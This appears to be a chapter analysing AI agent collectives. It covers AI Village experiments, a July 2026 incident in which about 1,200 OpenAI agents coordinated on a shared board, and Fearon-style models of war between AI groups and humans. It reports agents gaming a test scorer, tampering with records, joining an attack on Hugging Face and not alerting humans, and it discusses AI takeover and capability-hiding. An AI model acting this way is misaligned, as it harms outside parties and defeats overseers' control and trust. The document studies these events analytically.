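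The AI Village team reports that agents routinely divide up work, and that in 2025 they helped one another even while competing to sell the most merchandise. In January 2026, when the organisers asked the agents to elect a leader, the GPT agents formed an infrastructure team for the election. This is a small example of agents grouping by developer, as Hanson's clans might lead us to expect. But the GPT agents could have formed the team without any loyalty to one another, since similar models tend to pick the same task.

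The election took several attempts. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how GPT-5 set up an online ballot that never opened. The agents voted in the chat instead, and three candidates tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff 7–1 and chose to build a piece of interactive fiction. The next day, some agents thought they had to hold another election, until GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term lasted a week. Three days later they voted again, and DeepSeek won 9–0.

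The agents treated the result as binding, since they worked on the winner's project whether or not they had voted for it. But the organisers had created the role of leader and had already told the agents that the leader would choose the goal.

In June 2025, the organisers gave the agents a "holiday" with no set goal, and AI Digest reports that the agents established a rotating leadership. This may be better evidence of whether agents would choose leaders on their own, but people could still write in the chat at the time, so someone may have suggested it.

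### A leader that nobody removed

In June 2026 the organisers tried a stronger form of leadership. They had first asked five agents to train a leader of their own by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on chosen examples). AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents wanted little more than a tool for handing out tasks. The agents first picked a model too small for the job, then trained a larger one on only 22 examples after the organisers stepped in.

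AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) describes how the organisers then told four agents to follow the new leader, but allowed them to replace it by a unanimous vote. Within minutes of starting, the leader had decided that the group would build a dashboard of Village statistics and had given each agent a part to build. The group made more than 50 sets of changes to the code in a week. When the leader ran out of credits, the others reviewed one another's work until it returned.

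The agents never voted to remove their leader, even though it sent them orders in capital letters and forbade them to pause. AI Village suggests that their preference for consensus protected the leader, and that its constant orders left them no time to judge its performance. This may be right, but the organisers had also told the leader to keep everyone busy and the others to follow it. We can't tell from one week whether the agents accepted the leader's authority or were following the organisers' instructions.

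### Disputes and expulsions

Agents in the Village have also held something like trials. In one game, they built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. The group could vote out anyone it suspected. Kozobarich reports that DeepSeek found badly indented code by GPT-5, converted the spacing into a string of Es and Gs, and presented this as a possible hidden message about eggs. There was no hidden message, but the agents voted GPT-5 out.

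They also expelled an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure was genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let their verdict stand, and one of them later said that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The organisers had written the rule about expulsion, but the agents chose to uphold the verdict, which the administrator had not ordered them to reverse.

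Evidence did not always settle disputes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but Sonnet was so insistent that others began to doubt the logs. The agent that had first spotted the confession apologised.

Outside the game, the agents have little power over a member that ignores them. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that in November 2026 two agents asked DeepSeek to stop filling the chat with status updates, and that it posted eight more after the second request.

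### How often does coordination fail?

Agents in the Village seem to have regular trouble coordinating. The AI Village team says agents have damaged shared code or interfered with one another's work in every goal so far. In the week of the election, each of the first three attempts to repair the interactive fiction introduced a new fault or left unwanted files behind. DeepSeek then completed a collection of 40 articles on a computer the others couldn't reach. It tried to send the file through the chat in 12 pieces, but the first was too long and arrived incomplete.

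False beliefs also spread through the group. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed it, which wasted more than eight hours. She adds that a single agent given one of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. Dividing the work seems to have brought little overall benefit.

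Human help also contributed a lot to some early successes. The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025, when viewers could help them in the chat. A later group of more capable agents raised less, and AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this partly to the loss of that help.

### The six features

Judged by the features of a political group set out at the start, the Village comes much closer than Moltbook:

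| Feature | Moltbook | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conventions | Yes, within some forums | Yes, such as voting in the chat |
| Differentiated roles | Agents keep to certain topics but rarely depend on one another | Yes, though the organisers prompted most of the leadership |
| Binding decisions | No clear case | Elections and expulsions, under the organisers' rules |
| Enforcement | Criticism and low votes | Expulsion in one game, and little outside it |
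| Persistence when members leave | The site lasts, but most forums fade within hours | Weak, because newcomers seldom use the guides left for them |
| Aims of the group's own | None established | None that the organisers have noticed |

The Village has at times been an organised group, and under the organisers' rules it briefly had some features of a political one, but it has not created a lasting authority of its own. The agents write onboarding guides and lists of lessons, but Kozobarich observes that they don't point new members to the guides and then relearn the same lessons. The AI Village team has seen individual agents drift from their assigned goals. It has not seen agents pursue goals for the collective, though it acknowledges that closer study of the records might reveal this.

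### Scale without control

Open platforms provide evidence that experiments have lacked. Moltbook has had far more agents than any of the simulations, and its eight-month record shows a decline that a nine-day study could not. The Village mixes models from competing developers, and they sometimes catch one another's mistakes. For instance, when DeepSeek reported posting seven technical comments on other people's software projects, Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found none.

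Causes are much harder to identify. On Moltbook, we often can't tell whether an agent chose to write a post or its owner asked for it. Tekofsky warns that we can't separate a model's tendencies from its history in the Village, because each model has only one instance and one set of memories. The team considers DeepSeek the agent most inclined to appoint itself leader. This may be a trait of the model, or DeepSeek may be influenced by notes recording that it once won an election. It also can't process images and sometimes needs others to operate programs for it, which would give it more reason to hand out tasks. The organisers could test these explanations by starting a fresh copy without the notes, or by giving the same notes to a model that can see the screen.

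Language models also wrote most of the Village's weekly histories, and AI Digest warns that these may contain errors. The report of a rotating leadership in 2025 is based on one of these summaries. Researchers can check such reports against the full records the project has made available.

One goal was a contest to complete as many computer games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games they were winning, and those that copied them scored higher than they would have on their own. When the organisers repeated the contest without agents sharing information in the chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. The organisers could test whether agents need a leader in the same way, by running a goal once with a leader and once without, starting from the same memories each time.

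## The agents that organised themselves in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

People gave AI agents a place to meet on Moltbook and in the AI Village, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI made one for themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and nobody had assigned them roles. The incident therefore comes closer than any of the experiments to showing what agents do of their own accord.

Wijk and colleagues, who work at METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI, wrote the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents looked for ways to cheat on a test, some tampered with records of their own actions, and about 700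 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and its own closed environment. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which they had not intended. The agents installed software through a shared internal service that did not hide one agent's activity from the others. Agents that got stuck explored the service and noticed that there were other agents.

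On the evening of 8 July, one of the agents decided that its task was impossible. It later named itself PHASEONE10841 after that task. It realised it could leave short messages on the service for others to find, and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

PHASEONE10841 had not intended to create an organisation. When others answered, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment and formed a collective. It was partly right, since other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier without its knowledge. OpenAI's agents had also been making such boards in training since May. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on how AI agents come to misbehave, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage on 4 July, which erased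 the board agents were using. The agents had a new one by 8 July.

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in a disaster who gather on whatever channel still works when their usual ones fail. He cautions that the agents' repeatedly finding the same channel may not show that they tend to seek company, since similar agents with the same tools may all have noticed it independently.

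Most agents took no part. If OpenAI started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that reached the board, so we can't tell whether the others ignored the board, never came across it, or had tasks they could do alone.

### Coordinators, owners and recruiters

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder joined the board. It had a much larger budget left and called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name). The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of notes on what the agents had found and which projects were under way.

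PHASEONE[big] then began to organise the work of hundreds of agents. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, though its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

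Other agents took on narrower roles:

| Role | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Opened the board and passed on its notes | PHASEONE10841 |
| General coordinator | Started projects and assigned work across them | PHASEONE[big] |
| Owner | Looked after one project or shared file | US58, which PHASEONE[big] put in charge of a project |
| Recruiter | Found volunteers for risky experiments | Long-running agents that PHASEONE[big] appointed |
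| Coordinator of the attack | Assigned agents to different "lanes" | JAN183411 and LILY |

PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it did not direct the attack. JAN183411 became one of the main coordinators soon after making a technical breakthrough that the others wanted to build on. Its influence seems to have come more from useful knowledge than from promotion to an office.

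By the definitions used earlier, these agents were coordinators, but it is less clear that any of them was a leader. Simon describes the hierarchy as temporary delegation that others accepted, and finds no evidence of stable ranks, enforceable commands or control over resources. The mix of messages also suggests that giving orders was a small part of the activity on the board. Only 3,810 messages concerned coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes, while 19,261 were requests and 37,386 shared information or ideas. These numbers are approximate because the investigators sorted the messages by simple patterns in their wording.

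This fits the earlier argument about coordination. Every agent could read the same board, so they didn't need a central agent to relay messages. But a board doesn't stop fifty agents from starting the same job, and PHASEONE[big] gave duplicated work as its reason for stepping in.

### How a convention caught on

The agents soon had common ways of naming themselves, marking a question and splitting a file into pieces. Personal mailboxes show how such a convention could spread. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it to the others, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, probably independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Another five hours passed before any agent left a message there.

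The idea then spread. One agent inspected another's inbox, decided to adopt the "new convention" and set up an inbox of its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

The agents started using mailboxes without a coordinator ordering them to. This resembles the experiment in which populations of agents settled on a name, except that mailboxes also saved agents from reading a very long list. An agent could use one for convenience without treating it as a rule.

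### Holds and vetoes

Rules about shared property are more informative because an agent can gain by breaking them. The agents used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, "STOP" to halt work, "VETO" to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent in charge of a project or file.

In one case, a team depended on a shared file that agent B owned. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy, but hesitated to replace the file because only B was supposed to change it. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would make no changes itself. Within a few days of the board's first message, the team had a rule, an exception for emergencies and a precedent for when the exception applied.

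Another agent considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for access to private data. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email." Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack itself. The veto seems to have stopped the email, but the first agent already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway.

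At other times the rules failed. One agent announced an important step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, so their silence can't count as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious. A third saw many agents violating a hold but decided to keep respecting it.

This last agent is better evidence of a binding rule than the obeyed veto, because it complied when others did not, but we don't know what it gave up by waiting. The investigators found these cases in an enormous record and did not measure how often agents kept the rules. That would require finding all the agents that had a reason to break a particular hold and counting how many respected it.

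### Proving who sent a message

Orders and vetoes are of little use if anyone can forge them, and an agent could post on the board under any name. Many names were also easy to confuse because agents had derived them from their tasks. For instance, three agents with the same task called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Soon afterwards an agent called CDA23, an important coordinator that day, posted a message with a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. It then adds a code to each message that only the secret key can produce, and anyone can check the code with the published key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

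Some agents meant to sign only important instructions, such as permission to go ahead. They recognised that an order's authority depends on who gives it. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever first published the key, not who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Sacrifice and pressure

Some of the agents' experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, or ruin its chance of passing its task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer, 53927, promised to report back but never did. After about ten minutes, the others concluded that it would not return and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

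An agent called KAM1196A agreed to a similar experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that continuity and fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators did not establish whether it went ahead.

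Many volunteers believed, like KAM1196A, that they had little left to lose. To see why this matters, suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or 3 extra passes on average:

| Volunteer's own chance of passing | What it gives up | How much it must value another agent's pass, relative to its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 of a pass | At least 1/150 |
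| 50% | 0.5 of a pass | At least 1/6 |

With these invented figures, an agent that has almost no chance of succeeding at its own task would volunteer if it cared even very slightly about others. An agent that cared only about its own task would still refuse. The volunteers therefore seem to have cared about something besides their own success, but for most of them, volunteering doesn't show that they cared about it very much.

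Other agents persuaded EARLY[big] to sacrifice itself, even though it had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance. It reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. An agent called 49903 made the opposite choice. It had proposed a kind of risky experiment that several others then tried, but when its own turn came, it decided that the risk to its task was too great and called off the experiment minutes before finishing.

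Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although the earlier argument would lead us to expect it in a group of 1,200. Agents often took up whatever work was available without asking what they would gain. This is consistent with the theory if the members share an aim or if helping takes little effort, as posting a discovery on the board did. Some free-riders may also have escaped notice, because an agent that only reads others' results leaves fewer traces than one that shares its own.

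### Why they joined the attack

The attack drew in most of the agents that were on the board at the time. Of 533 that had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons they expressed. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
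| Information about the scorer, the program they expected to grade them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that their task concerned | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour | 21 |

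If the labels are right, three quarters of these agents joined without mentioning an assignment. The attack spread mainly because the agents wanted the same information and heard that others had found a promising place to look. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators did not check the labels in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may differ from what caused it to act.

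Some agents refused. One, quoted in *Deviant Machines* from OpenAI's own report, called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." More often, agents recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task and took part anyway. In between 3 and 6 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent considered whether to alert a human, but none did. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the board, where the agents that read them were often involved in the same activity.

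### Organising around a mistake

The agents' largest projects rested on the false belief that the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers. They put enormous effort into getting round this check, which OpenAI was not running. Simon points out that an agent learned much of what it believed from other agents' messages, so an error could spread in the same way as a discovery. Signing messages did not help, because a signature can confirm who made a claim but not whether the claim is true.

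Wijk and colleagues think the group still reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some experiments required one agent to finish its run while others waited to see the result. But the group did not achieve its main aim in the period studied, and the researchers find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

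A second incident gives more reason for doubt. From May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, under more than 3,700 names. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs their activity from the wiki's public archive. The agents' ways of coordinating converged within a day, but across 510 groups of agents the paper found no robust link between coordination and progress. This shows that agents can quickly acquire the habits of an organisation without clearly getting more done, though the archive is incomplete, so the paper can't rule out a real benefit.

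### How reliable is the record?

The record of messages is fairly complete. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and found the likely author of 99 among their transcripts. Their interpretation is less certain because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

Wijk and colleagues warn that these analysts made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

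The other 95% or so of the attackers were instances of a single internal model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. That model also accounted for about 90% of the agents that a search of the transcripts found using the board. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The 1,200 agents are therefore closer to one case than to 1,200 independent ones, and other models might behave quite differently given the same tasks and the same chance to communicate.

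### A collective authority?

Grinbaum argues that the agents had created an authority above themselves, which he calls "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board they wrote on. By authority he means only that agents treated what the collective prescribed as a reason to act, whether or not it had any right to do so. He compares the Board to a queue, which consists only of the people standing in it but still constrains each of them.

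On this account, the Board had no ruler. Different agents coordinated at different times, and the work continued when they stopped. It would therefore be misleading to describe PHASEONE[big] as the agents' ruler. Grinbaum thinks such stories appeal to people because they are easier to follow than 70,000 messages. Within days, news reports described a "swarm" and a "hierarchical quasi-government".

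He compares this with the story in the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together, because their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to take the punishment. The records of the incident contain no such oath. PHASEONE10841's first message was only a request for help, though it may one day be mistaken for the founding of an AI society. Grinbaum also warns that blaming the Board could distract from the people who designed and ran the agents.

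A more modest reading is that the agents had the same problem, met on the same channel and had learned to work in teams. The evidence for this is strong. According to *Deviant Machines*, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the discussion on the board concerned those tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, so we would expect many to respond to the same situation in the same way.

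Experiments since the incident also suggest that small differences in wording can determine whether agents start to coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with connected tasks shared a file workspace, but nobody told them that other agents existed. With one model, the agents coordinated in 50 out of 50 simulated worlds when their instructions included a reminder to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 out of 50 without the reminder. A second, separately built version gave the same result.

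*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the incident with agents that could not finish their tasks. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for the agents to start coordinating on it, although nobody had assigned them that channel. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely asked one another for help, but did so much more often when the prompt said they had been trained to collaborate.

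These experiments help explain how the incident began. A reminder to check the workspace is an ordinary instruction that a developer could include without intending agents to form a group. The experiments explain much less about what happened later, when agents appointed recruiters, argued over holds and reminded one another of promises.

The two readings can both be true, since, as Simon observes, one account can explain how training produced a behaviour while another explains how the resulting group worked. But they differ in what we need to know to predict an agent's next move. For most of the agents that joined the attack, it was probably enough to know that they had an impossible task and had heard about a promising lead. To predict what KAM1196A would do, we would also need to know that it had made a promise and that another agent was holding it to that promise.

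A defender of the deflationary reading could reply that training in teamwork teaches agents to keep promises to their teammates, so we still don't need the Board to explain this behaviour. That may be where the behaviour came from. But if training produces agents that defer to whatever collective they find, those agents will be easier to organise, as we would expect from Grinbaum's account. The deflationary reading better explains why the agents gathered and why most of them joined in, while Grinbaum's account better describes a few striking cases, and we don't know how typical those were.

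### The six features in July 2026

Judged by the six features of a political group, the agents did much better than those on Moltbook, and they did so without the organisers who set the rules in the AI Village:

| Feature | Evidence from the incident | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conventions | Common message formats, mailboxes, holds and signatures | Clearly present |
| Differentiated roles | Coordinators, owners, recruiters and volunteers | Clearly present, but no agent spoke for the whole group |
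| Binding decisions | Agents obeyed some holds and vetoes, and felt bound by promises | Present in some cases |
| Enforcement | Pressure and complaints | Weak |
| Persistence when members leave | Notes passed to successors, and conventions that newcomers adopted | Partly present |
| Aims of the group's own | Helping peers and building up shared capabilities | Partly present |

The group's aims are hard to classify because so many agents had the same problem. A general way to pass the test would have helped most of them, so they could work on it together while each served its own task. Better evidence of a group aim is that some agents did work that could benefit only others, such as leaving behind a program that would report to the board after their own run had ended.

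At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the investigators don't know why. All eleven agents that their analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that remained. Yet CDA23 was coordinating others that day, and agents that found the board later also began signing their messages. The group's conventions survived the loss of its main coordinators, but we can't tell whether the attack would have recovered, since the group had lost many ordinary members too.

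The lack of reported enforcement is the main reason to hesitate before calling this a political group. The agents urged one another to keep promises and complained about broken holds, but Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that lost access to the board or to anyone's help for breaking a rule. No agent made agreements with outsiders on behalf of the rest, either. The closest they came to dealing with outsiders as a group was the veto of a single email. The group was organised and had the beginnings of political authority. It may not have needed more authority than that, because agents that want the same thing have less reason to police one another.

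One of the three investigators wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover by AI systems. The feared next step is a group of agents that hides inside an AI company and recruits each new model as it arrives. Such a group would have to welcome newcomers and hand on its work, as the July agents did. But those agents directed most of their deception at an automated scorer, seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and depended on OpenAI to keep them running.

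## When a group of AIs and a human society have opposed aims

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. A later group of AI agents might control enough computers, money or weapons to survive attempts to switch it off. If it also wanted things that people refused to give up, the two sides might go to war. But a war would destroy things both sides valued, so both could usually do better by agreeing in advance on a division close to the one they expected from fighting.

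Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. Each state may have reason to hide what it knows about its own strength, or the states may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between AI systems and people.

### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

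Suppose an AI group and a human society both want control of a country's computing power, which is worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI group has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

| | Expected result of war | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| AI side | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Humans | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

Any deal that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide because war would destroy 0.2. In general, if the AI side wins with probability *p*, and war destroys *a* for the AI side and *h* for humans, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *h*.

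Opposed aims are therefore not enough to explain a war, since the two sides in this example want exactly opposite things and could still reach a deal. Stronger desires narrow the range of acceptable deals, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each side hopes to win. If both sides cared ten times as much about the computers and no more about the damage, each cost would fall to 0.01, and the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61.

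The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. If only one side could control a machine, they could draw lots for it, with the AI side given a 60% chance of winning. Mafia families apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lot. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. The real difficulty, he argues, is getting them to abide by the result, since whoever lost the draw might decide to fight after all.

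### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but humans put it at 0.3. Humans then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so they offer the AI side at most 0.4. The AI side still wants at least 0.5, so no deal exists that both would accept.

This happens whenever the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war. Here they differ by 0.3, and the costs add up to 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, the AI side would accept as little as 0.4 and humans would offer up to 0.5, so they could make a deal even though their estimates still differed.

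Goldstein gives several reasons why the result of such a war would be hard to predict. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and nobody has fought a war of this kind before. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory, and biological weapons that kill people may not harm machines. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.

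These are reasons for uncertainty, which is different from disagreement. If neither side knew who would win and both put the AIs' chance of winning at 0.5, they could agree on any AI share between 0.4 and 0.6. Goldstein recognises this and adds that AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. People may also be overconfident, because many assume that AI systems will never be more than obedient tools.

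In Fearon's stricter view, rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires private information and some obstacle to sharing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia underestimated their army. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

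An AI group that had found a flaw it could use to shut down a power grid would be in a similar position. People might not believe the group, because a weaker one could make the same claim as a bluff. If the group revealed the flaw to prove its claim, engineers could fix it.

Powell argues that private information can't explain prolonged wars very well. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so we might expect wars that arise from ignorance to end once both sides have learned this. After a few years, they usually know a good deal about one another. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures Powell cites from later work by Fearon.

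### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides can agree on every probability and still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a stake of 1. The AI side would win a war now with probability 0.3, but a war in the second period with probability 0.9. Whoever wins a war now keeps the stakes of both periods. As before, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

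If the two sides stay at peace in the first period, the AI side can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war in the second, so it won't accept less than that. Humans can therefore get at most 0.2 in the second period, even if the AI side lets them have everything in the first.

| | Humans | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Peace, on the best terms humans can expect | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
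| A binding deal | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

Humans do better by attacking now, although both sides would gain from the binding deal in the last row. The AI side would like to promise humans 0.4 in the second period and keep 0.6 for itself. But when that period came, it could get at least 0.8 by threatening war, and nobody could make it keep its promise. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it expects to dislike the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

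Whether peace is possible depends on the size of the shift. If the AI side's chance rose only to 0.7, humans could get up to 0.4 in the second period and 1.4 overall, so peace would be possible. With these figures, peace is possible only if the chance rises no higher than 0.8. Even then, the AI side would have to demand less than the most it could get.

A longer future gives the declining side more reason to start a preventive war. In Fearon's own version there is no last period, and each period counts for δ times as much as the one before. The growing side can demand as much as the other will accept without fighting. If the growing side's chance of victory jumps once, from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the declining side attacks whenever δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *h*(1 − δ)², where *h* is the declining side's loss from fighting. If δ is 0.9, *h* is 0.1 and the AI side's chance starts at 0.3, a rise to 0.34 is enough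 to cause a war. Such a small rise can be enough because the AI side can compensate humans only in the first period, while humans would get worse terms in every period after that.

This result depends on the victor keeping its gains. It is doubtful that people could keep theirs by defeating one group of AIs, because somebody might build another. If a human victory secured only half of the second period's stake on average, humans in the two-period example would expect 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.95 from war, less than the 1.2 they could get from peace. The case for a preventive war against AIs is therefore weaker if the technology is easy to rebuild.

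The AI side may also be the one in decline. A group of agents that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model might have a 30% chance of winning now and no chance later. It would expect a payoff of 0.5 from an immediate war. But humans could keep the peace by giving it 0.6 in the first period and nothing in the second, which would leave both sides better off than war. A declining side is easier to compensate in advance if it is already weak, provided it can own what it receives.

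Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift mainly towards AI systems, because developers can improve models fairly predictably with more data and computation, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve AI themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since rational parties may be able to adjust a deal step by step if power changes gradually.

Some deals would change the balance of power. If an AI group let people install an off-switch, people could use it later to demand more. Goldstein thinks a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves would have no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement would shift power to a limited extent. This overstates the problem, since peace is still possible in the example above if the AI side's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The harder task is to make sure the improvement stops there.

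An advantage to striking first creates the same difficulty. Suppose the AI side would win with a probability of 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if humans did. It would refrain from attacking only if it got a share of at least 0.65, and humans would need at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole. Fearon doubts that this problem is often severe enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders saw a great advantage in striking first in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July.

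### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war might escalate. States at war often observe limits, such as sparing cities, staying within a certain region or not using nuclear weapons. Each side has to expect the other to observe the same limit, which is easier if there is an obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a place a focal point. A coastline is a good focal point because an attack across the water is unmistakable.

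In Goldstein's game, the first number in each cell is the AI side's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AIs fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| AIs fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Goldstein worries that AIs and people would have too little in common to develop that confidence. AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and their data centres may be in human cities.

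Fearon's article raises a doubt about this argument. He considers a similar game in which neither side wants to attack unless the other does, and thinks the two could easily avoid a conflict by talking to each other. An AI group and a government could likewise agree that one would leave hospitals alone if the other left certain data centres alone. Even two very different sides could make this agreement, as long as each had something it wanted to protect. Goldstein's concern is more serious if they can't communicate, or can't tell whether the other has broken the agreement.

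### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause, along with political changes that could make war less likely in general:

| Cause | Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information failures | Better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how models work, war games, and AIs that reason about evidence as people do | AIs may hide what they can do |
| Power shifts | A cap on the growth of capabilities, and limits on AIs improving other AIs | Someone has to enforce the cap on every developer |
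| Missing focal points | Greater similarity, such as AIs with bodies, separate civilian and military AIs, or a territory for AIs | Territory and bodies could also make AIs stronger |
| No single cause | Political participation, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic AI state | Lessons from human democracies may not apply |

The remedies can work against one another. Better measurement would help if humans wrongly put the AI side's chance of winning a conflict at 0.3. But if it revealed that this chance was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.9, humans would have a reason to attack while they were still likely to win. Measurement is therefore safer if there is also a credible cap on the AI side's growth.

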